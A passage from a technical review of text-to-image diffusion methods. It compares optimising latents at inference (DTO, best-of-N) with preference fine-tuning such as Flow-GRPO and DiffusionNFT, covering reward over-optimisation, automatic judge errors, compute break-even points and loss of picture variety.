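Removing the pull-back clearly leads to reward hacking. The target score rises by almost 4 points, while ImageReward falls below that of the unsteered model. The pictures become noisy, and their distance from real photographs is 236, compared with 135 for the unsteered model and 131 with the pull-back. But a stronger pull-back, with a constant weight of 0.5, lowered HPSv2 to 31.43 and ImageReward to 0.336.

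Editing the finished latent directly reached a higher HPSv2 score than DNO did in seven minutes, and it required no more denoising after generating the original picture. Its VQAScore and ImageReward were well below those of best-of-10, which is another reason not to judge these methods by their target reward.

The direct edit's lower HPSv2 score, 34.06 against 44.49, probably comes from the size of the steps. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the edit's restricted optimisation space, but in their formula, DTO without the pull-back also just adds multiples of the reward gradient to the finished latent, so both versions can reach the same latents.

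Step size also complicates the finding that early steps matter far more than late ones. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the sampler gives early predictions several times more weight than late ones in the finished latent, so the same learning rate changes the picture much less when only the late half is optimised. A better comparison is between the two ends of the path, changing the starting noise and editing the finished latent. Changing the noise gave twice the ImageReward score (0.508 against 0.255), so early changes do seem better, probably because the network can still turn them into a coherent picture. Changing only the noise also gave 81% of DTO's gain in HPSv2 and 72% of its gain in ImageReward, so most of the benefit doesn't require adjusting the predictions.

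Na and colleagues found the opposite pattern for DATE. With the number of updates held constant, updates in the middle and late steps worked better than early ones. The two results are compatible because DATE has to score an estimate of the finished picture, which is poor in the early steps, while DTO scores a finished picture and then goes back to change the beginning of the sampling path.

### Choosing a different reward

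With CLIPScore as the reward, DTO improved faithfulness more clearly. It raised VQAScore on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 70.36 to 83.14, compared with 79.47 for best-of-10. On Stable Diffusion 3, DTO reached 88.60 and best-of-10 reached 87.35. Best-of-10 had the higher ImageReward score on both models (0.351 against 0.241 on Stable Diffusion 1.5), so this reward helped DTO match the prompt better but did less for overall preference.

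DTO raised CLIPScore from 28.98 to 44.56 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, while best-of-10 reached only 32.71. Much of that gain is probably reward hacking, although some of it carried over to VQAScore.

DTO can't make up for something the image model never learned. When prompted for Keqing, a character from the video game *Genshin Impact*, Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew someone else, and DTO's optimised picture still looked nothing like her. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the starting path, which came from a model with little information about the character. DTO also needs a reward with gradients, so it can't yet optimise for a closed model's evaluations or a person's choices.

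## Sampling against fine-tuning: best-of-16 and Flow-GRPO

Fine-tuning takes a lot of computation once, whereas for every prompt, best-of-16 takes about 16 times as long as generating a single image. Two studies from November 2026 compare fine-tuning with best-of-N directly.

### How fine-tuning on preferences works

Two methods from 2023, DDPO and Diffusion-DPO, shaped later work. DDPO treats denoising as a series of decisions. It generates a picture, scores it and makes the steps that led to a high score more likely. Diffusion-DPO adds noise to both pictures in a preference pair and trains the model to improve more at denoising the preferred picture than the other one. It needs no reward model and generates no pictures during training.

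Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, brought DDPO's kind of reinforcement learning to flow-matching models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5. Each round works like this:

1. Draw a group of 24 pictures for one prompt and score each of them.
2. Give picture i the advantage A_i = (r_i − mean) / (standard deviation), where r_i is its reward and the mean and deviation are those of the group.
3. For each denoising step, compute ρ, the step's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that drew the picture.
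4. Adjust the weights to increase the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A) − β·KL, where the KL term measures the distance from the original model.
5. Continue with fresh pictures.

The clipping removes the incentive to change a step's probability by more than a small fraction ε, so no single group can change the model much.

Suppose six of the 24 pictures get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct picture has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all 24 get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Partial credit makes this less common. With the GenEval reward, a picture with three stop signs instead of four still gets 0.75.

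A deterministic sampler causes a problem here, because it offers no alternative steps to compare. Liu and colleagues therefore add noise during training and correct for it:

x_{t+Δt} = x_t + [v + (σ_t²/2t)(x_t + (1 − t)v)]Δt + σ_t√|Δt| · ε

Here, v is the predicted velocity, ε is fresh Gaussian noise and σ_t sets the noise's strength. Time runs from 1 (noise) to 0 (picture), so Δt is negative. The correction in the brackets keeps the added noise from changing the distribution of latents at any stage. Each step is now a draw from a Gaussian with a known mean, which makes ρ easy to compute and turns the KL term into a squared difference between two velocities. Training uses only 10 denoising steps, which makes it more than four times as fast. The pictures are blurry and their colours drift, but the reward can still rank them. After training, the model uses 40 steps without added noise.

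With GenEval's own rules as the reward, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's overall score rose from 0.63 to 0.95 and its position score from 0.24 to 0.99, whereas steering with preference rewards hardly improved positions. Some of this gain carried over to T2I-CompBench++, which uses different objects and wording. The score there for left, right, above and below rose from 0.29 to 0.54.

*DiffusionNFT* (2025) introduced a method that needs no step probabilities. It adds noise to finished pictures, as in ordinary training, and learns from the good and bad ones together. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) gives its two blends of the old velocity and the new one:

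v⁺ = (1 − β)v_old + βv
v⁻ = (1 + β)v_old − βv

Here β is a mixing weight. Training fits v⁺ to high-reward pictures and v⁻ to low-reward ones. With β = 1 and v_old = 0.30, training on a good picture whose true velocity is 0.40 moves v toward 0.40. Training on a bad picture whose true velocity is 0.25 moves 0.60 − v toward 0.25, which moves v toward 0.35, away from the bad picture's velocity. *DiffusionNFT* reports up to 25 times the efficiency of Flow-GRPO. The tuned model also works without guidance, which halves the time per picture.

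### Reward hacking during training

Fine-tuning can exploit a reward, as noise optimisation can, and the damage then affects every picture the model later generates. Liu and colleagues trained with and without the KL term and scored the results on DrawBench, whose prompts they had not used in training. DeQA measures blur, damaged textures and similar flaws.

| Training | Target score | Aesthetic score | DeQA | ImageReward |
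|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval reward, no KL term | 0.63 → 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval reward, with KL term | 0.63 → 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| PickScore reward, no KL term | 21.72 → 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore reward, with KL term | 21.72 → 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

Training on the GenEval reward without the KL term produced correct but ugly pictures. Adding the term preserved most of the model's image quality at the same GenEval score, though training took longer. Liu and colleagues conclude from the learning curves that stopping training early is not equivalent to using the KL term.

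Training on PickScore without the KL term made the model converge on a single style and produce nearly identical pictures from different starting noises. This was the worst effect of the training, but the table doesn't show it because each score measures one picture at a time.

### One tuned picture against the best of 16

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compares the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with its public Flow-GRPO version, which was trained on the GenEval reward with the KL term. The 398 test prompts follow GenEval's templates but were not among the training prompts. Of these, 258 combine familiar objects in harder ways, such as three objects in three colours. The other 140 use everyday objects that the reward's detector can't recognise.

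Different models selected and judged the pictures. InternVL3.5-8B, a VLM, scored each of 16 pictures from the original model by the probability it assigned to "yes" when asked whether the picture showed the prompt, and selected the one with the highest score. A picture counted as correct only if it passed two judges. The VLM judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, answered separate questions about objects, counts, colours and positions. The detector judge applied GenEval's rules to objects found by OWLv2, which was not used in the training.

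Bhatnagar fixed the picker, the number of pictures, the guidance scale and one main test in a time-stamped plan before generating any test pictures. In that test, one picture from the original model was correct for 41.2% of prompts, best-of-16 for 58.8% and one picture from the tuned model for 68.0%. Best-of-16 was 9.3 points behind the tuned model (95% interval 5.7 to 12.8).

However, the result depended heavily on the judge. Best-of-16 was 9.6 points behind when scored by the detector judge alone, but 2.0 points ahead when scored by the VLM judge alone. Bhatnagar therefore asked three labellers who had not helped design the study to judge the pictures without knowing which model had made them.

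In the first check, the labellers judged best-of-16 correct for 70.4% of prompts and the tuned model correct for 75.9%, a gap of 5.5 points. Bhatnagar decided on this check after seeing the main result, so a second check, planned before its pictures were drawn, is stronger evidence. The gap in that check was 6.5 points (2.0 to 11.1). The labellers agreed closely, though most pictures had only one label.

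A third check tested how much a better way of choosing pictures would help. The two automatic judges chose the picture in one part, and a person looked through up to eight pictures for a correct one in the other. The table shows the original model's lead, in percentage points, over the tuned model with a single picture, so negative numbers mean the tuned model was better.

| Who picked, and from how many | All 398 prompts | 319 without a position | 79 with a position |
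|---|---|---|---|
| VLM, 16 pictures, first check | −5.5 | +2.2 | −36.7 |
| VLM, 16 pictures, second check | −6.5 | +1.6 | −39.2 |
| Larger VLM (38B), 16 pictures | −2.3 | +5.6 | −34.2 |
| Both automatic judges, 8 pictures | −9.3 | +0.3 | −48.1 |
| Both automatic judges, 32 pictures | −4.8 | +4.1 | −40.5 |
| A person, 8 pictures | 0.0 | +10.0 | −40.5 |

The overall gap comes from prompts that specify positions, such as "a photo of a crown right of a sunflower". On these, the tuned model leads by 34 to 48 points, regardless of how the best of the 16 images is chosen. On other prompts, best-of-16 and the tuned model score about the same. This fine-tuning would probably give no advantage to users who never specify positions, but a very large one to users who often do.

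When people picked the pictures, the original model's first three included a correct one for 76.2% of prompts that didn't specify a position, compared with 75.9% for one picture from the tuned model. For prompts that did specify a position, the original model's eight pictures included a correct one 51.9% of the time, compared with 92.4% for the tuned model's one. The labellers saw the original model's pictures one after another until one passed, which gave that model up to eight chances of a mistaken pass. Its 10-point lead in the table's last row may therefore be too high. This bias can't explain the tuned model's lead on positions, because it favours the original model.

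Fine-tuning also did worse on prompts that gave numbers for two kinds of object, such as three books and four bottles. People judged best-of-16 correct 36.7% of the time and the tuned model 18.3%. The difference was again 18 points in the second check. This may be because Flow-GRPO's training prompts give a number for only one kind of object.

#### Why positions are different

For 38 of the 79 position prompts, none of the original model's eight pictures was correct, so no method of choosing among them could have found a correct one.

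The layout forms early in denoising, which is when the fine-tuning acts. On 33 prompts where fine-tuning gave a large gain, Bhatnagar let the tuned model run the first 8 of 40 steps and the original model finish. This kept 89% of the gain, while the reverse order kept only 30%. Editing a finished picture step by step, which Jaiswal and colleagues found helpful on complex prompts, might get positions right more often than generating more pictures, but Bhatnagar didn't test it.

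#### Other models and rewards

The results were similar for FLUX.1-dev, where best-of-16 was 8.1 points behind a single picture from a tuned version. No person checked those pictures. Best-of-16 was 4.7 points behind the DiffusionNFT version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

Sampling compares more favourably with fine-tuning when the picture must contain text, because a text-reading program is good at picking the picture whose words best match the request. With this program choosing, the original model needed only about 5.6 pictures to match one from a version tuned on the same kind of reward. The only judge in this comparison was a VLM.

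### Why the automatic judges disagreed

On the pictures in the first human check, the detector judge measured nearly twice the gap that people saw, and the VLM judge measured no gap. The judges' error rates account for both results.

| Share of pictures the judge passed | Detector judge | VLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, best-of-16 | 78.9% | 95.0% |
| Correct, tuned model | 89.7% | 95.0% |
| Wrong, best-of-16 | 13.6% | 34.7% |
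| Wrong, tuned model | 9.4% | 18.8% |
| Best-of-16's lead (people: −5.5 points) | −10.8 points | +0.5 points |

The detector judge rejected too many correct pictures from the original model. Most of the difference came from its colour check, which uses the same CLIP classifier as the reward in training. The tuned model may have learned to draw colours that this kind of check recognises easily. When Bhatnagar replaced the classifier with one trained elsewhere, much of the bias remained, so the shared classifier explains only part of it.

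The VLM judge passed too many of best-of-16's mistakes. People found 29.6% of the best-of-16 pictures wrong, but the judge passed 34.7% of those, which added about 10 points to the score. The same kind of error added only about 4.5 points for the tuned model. Another VLM had chosen each best-of-16 picture over 15 others, so the mistakes that remained tended to be ones that VLMs miss. A VLM from a different family and one four times as large also passed too many of them.

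In the second check, the detector judge again exaggerated the gap, by 3.8 points, but that could be chance. The evidence of error is stronger for the VLM judge, which was off by 10.1 points.

Earlier comparisons may have the same problem. In the Flash-BoN test, a VLM picked the images and VQAScore, which also relies on a VLM, scored them. Best-of-N's narrow lead over ReNO may therefore be partly due to mistakes that both models missed.

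### Twenty prompts that only the tuned model solved

Fine-tuning might make correct pictures more frequent, or it might produce pictures that the original model can't. To find out which, Bhatnagar generated up to 128 pictures per prompt from each model, and a person checked the cases where only one model seemed to succeed. Both models produced at least one correct picture for 362 prompts. Only the tuned model succeeded on 20, only the original on 3, and neither on 13.

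The original model then had 1,024 attempts at each of the 20 prompts and solved ten of them. Eight of the other ten specify a position and odd colours, such as "a photo of a green laptop left of a pink pizza". People checked only the pictures that the judges had passed, so the original model may have solved a few more.

If the reward is 1 for a correct picture and 0 for a wrong one, exact KL-regularised training produces the reward-tilted distribution, which multiplies the odds of success by e^{1/β} on every prompt. Bhatnagar estimates that this factor averages about 6, which would raise a success rate of 50% to 86% and one of 5% to 24%.

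The gains varied far more between prompts than a common factor would allow, and they were larger on prompts where the original model was weak. With a common factor, the tuned model would have been correct 61.5% of the time, but it was correct 68.0% of the time. Flow-GRPO therefore seems to do more than reweight the original model's pictures evenly, though it mostly makes rare successes frequent.

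### When the training pays for itself

On an A100 GPU, either model takes 1.75 seconds per picture. The picker adds only 0.04 seconds for each candidate, so best-of-16 takes 28.7 seconds per prompt. If training takes H GPU-hours, the number of prompts needed to recover that time is

M = 3,600H / (28.7 − 1.75)

For 1,000 GPU-hours, this is 3,600,000 / 26.95, or about 134,000 prompts.

| Training | A100 GPU-hours | Prompts to break even with best-of-16 |
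|---|---|---|
| Round figure | 1,000 | 134,000 |
| Flow-GRPO on the GenEval reward | 2,000 | 267,000 |
| Cheaper recipe | 270 | 36,000 |

The 2,000-hour figure comes from the owner of the Flow-GRPO code repository and refers to A800 GPUs, which Bhatnagar counts as A100s. The lower-compute recipe, by Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), reached a GenEval score of 0.95 in about 90 hours on newer H100 GPUs. Bhatnagar counts each H100 hour as three A100 hours.

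A large image service could reach any of these numbers quickly, while a small studio might never reach them. But someone who downloads a public tuned model doesn't have to train it, so the model saves them time from the first picture.

The formula compares only computing time, but the two options also differ in quality. On position prompts, best-of-16 is slower and much less accurate. On most other prompts, fewer than 16 pictures may be enough, so fine-tuning would need more prompts to make up for its training time. Compared with best-of-4, it would need roughly 660,000 prompts to make up for 1,000 hours of training.

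Stopping weak candidates early also reduces sampling time. Bhatnagar paused all 16 pictures at step 16 of 40, scored previews and finished only the best two. This matched full best-of-16 in 15.1 seconds per prompt, which would double the break-even point to about 270,000 prompts for 1,000 hours of fine-tuning. However, Bhatnagar chose that setting after seeing the test results, and the setting fixed in advance lost 7.2 points of accuracy.

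### Drawing many pictures from both models

Bhatnagar's main comparison uses 16 pictures from the original model and one from the tuned model. In *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, Wang and Ying (2026) used the same number from each, up to 128. They tested four fine-tuning methods, including Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT, on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

For compositional prompts, they used models trained on GenEval's reward and tested them on GenEval 2, which is much harder. A VLM answered questions about each part of the prompt, and the score combines the probabilities of the correct answers. These are the scores of the best picture:

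| Pictures per prompt | Original model | Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.235 |
| 4 | 0.337 | 0.373 |
| 16 | 0.498 | 0.507 |
| 32 | 0.568 | 0.566 |
| 128 | 0.685 | 0.666 |

Flow-GRPO's lead over the original model had almost disappeared at 16 pictures, and the original model was ahead at 128. The other three methods followed the same pattern. The tuned models' lead shrank but did not reverse for text in pictures, and stayed roughly constant for preference. The preference result is only weak evidence about what people would prefer, because those models had been trained on PickScore and their pictures for new prompts were scored with HPSv2, which is similar to PickScore.

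#### The quantile argument

Wang and Ying explain these patterns by looking at the whole range of pictures a model draws for a prompt. Let Q(u) be the reward that a share u of those pictures don't exceed, so that Q(0.9) separates the best tenth from the rest. Let ΔQ(u) be the tuned model's Q(u) minus the original's, averaged over prompts. They prove that the tuned model's lead in best-of-N is

A_N = ∫₀¹ ΔQ(u) · N u^{N−1} du

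The factor N u^{N−1} is the weight given to each part of the range. At N = 1, all parts count equally, and as N grows, the weight shifts toward the top. The best tenth of the pictures has 10% of the weight at N = 1, 34% at N = 4 and 81% at N = 16.

Suppose fine-tuning raises the typical score but removes the rare excellent picture. The original model scores 0.2 on nine pictures out of ten and 1.0 on the tenth, while the tuned model always scores 0.6. With one picture, the original averages 0.28, far below the tuned model. If we keep the best of N pictures, the original's average is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9^N, which gives 0.48 for four pictures, 0.62 for seven and 0.85 for 16. The tuned model stays at 0.6 however many pictures it draws.

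The measurements fit this account. On GenEval 2, Flow-GRPO raised the middle of the range and lowered the top. For preference, it raised both.

#### Why the choice of picker matters

In their main experiments, Wang and Ying used the same score to pick the pictures and to evaluate them, so the curves show the best possible result from each set by that score. Real pickers fall well short of this. In Bhatnagar's study, at least one of 16 pictures from the original model passed both judges for 75.6% of prompts, but the VLM picker chose a passing picture for only 58.8%. With 32 pictures, the picker's result rose to just 60.3%.

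Wang and Ying also tried using one VLM to pick the pictures and another to judge them, and the original model still overtook Flow-GRPO. That makes the finding more convincing, but no person judged the pictures, and Bhatnagar's results show that a second VLM can miss the first one's mistakes.

The two studies partly disagree. With an ideal picker for both models, Bhatnagar found that the tuned model's lead shrank from 26.8 points with one picture to 11.8 with 32, but never reversed. On the hardest prompts, the tuned model was still ahead with 128 pictures. Differences between the prompts probably explain much of the disagreement. Bhatnagar's prompts follow the templates used in training, while GenEval 2's combine more elements, and Wang and Ying found the clearest reversal on the most complex of these. Fine-tuning seems to help most on prompts that resemble the training prompts, which would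 also explain why Flow-GRPO did badly when counting two kinds of object.

Most users won't generate 128 pictures for a request. For those who might, Wang and Ying offer a different training objective, QUPO. It rewards each picture for how much it raises the expected best score among k pictures, for every k up to 16. On GenEval 2, a model trained with QUPO scored 0.229 with one picture and 0.700 with 128, above the original model in both cases. On a second benchmark, ConceptMix, the two models were practically equal with 128 pictures.

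### Variety and preference

Even with the KL term, fine-tuning made pictures for the same prompt more alike. Counting near-duplicates as one, Bhatnagar estimated the number of clearly different pictures among 32 at 4.3 for the original model and 3.1 for the tuned model. Correct pictures also became less varied, so the loss of variety didn't come only from removing different kinds of mistake. Best-of-N returns one picture but doesn't make the others more alike, so someone choosing between several designs can still look through them.

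Wang and Ying also found less variety after fine-tuning, but they don't think it fully explains the reversal. QUPO's pictures were less varied than the original model's and still did better at large N. Best-of-N results depend on whether the fine-tuned model still produces the rare very good pictures.

Neither study had people choose which picture they liked better. Bhatnagar's labellers judged only whether a picture matched the prompt. Best-of-16 and the tuned model had almost the same PickScore (23.32 and 23.31), and both had aesthetic scores of about 5.4. These scores suggest that neither method made pictures less attractive on average, but they provide little evidence about fine-tuning for preference.

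The best evidence for that here is the Flow-GRPO model trained on PickScore, which raised ImageReward from 0.87 to 1.28. By the Bradley–Terry rule, people would prefer its picture to the base model's about 60% of the time. Singhal and colleagues got a similar increase on SDXL with best-of-4, but they also used ImageReward to pick the images, so a fair comparison would need human ratings of both methods on the same prompts.

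### Combining them

Developers can also use best-of-16 on a tuned model. With the same VLM picker, it raised the tuned model's accuracy from 68.0% to 77.8%, as scored by Bhatnagar's two judges, while best-of-16 on the original model reached 58.8% in the same time. For prompts like those in training, it is clearly better to draw the 16 pictures from the tuned model.

Adding a prompt rewriter is less simple. Bhatnagar, citing *PromptRL* (2026), notes that a Flow-GRPO model trained on GenEval loses accuracy when its prompts are reworded. Commercial systems reword prompts by default, so a model trained on short templates could lose part of its gain when deployed in one.

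*PromptRL* addresses this by training a language model to rewrite the prompts while the image model trains on the resulting pictures. The image model learns from varied wordings, and the rewriter learns which wordings suit that model. The varied wordings also partly restored the variety of the pictures without lowering their quality. Training only the rewriter, as RePrompt does, achieves less; it raised FLUX.1-dev's GenEval score only from 0.66 to 0.76.
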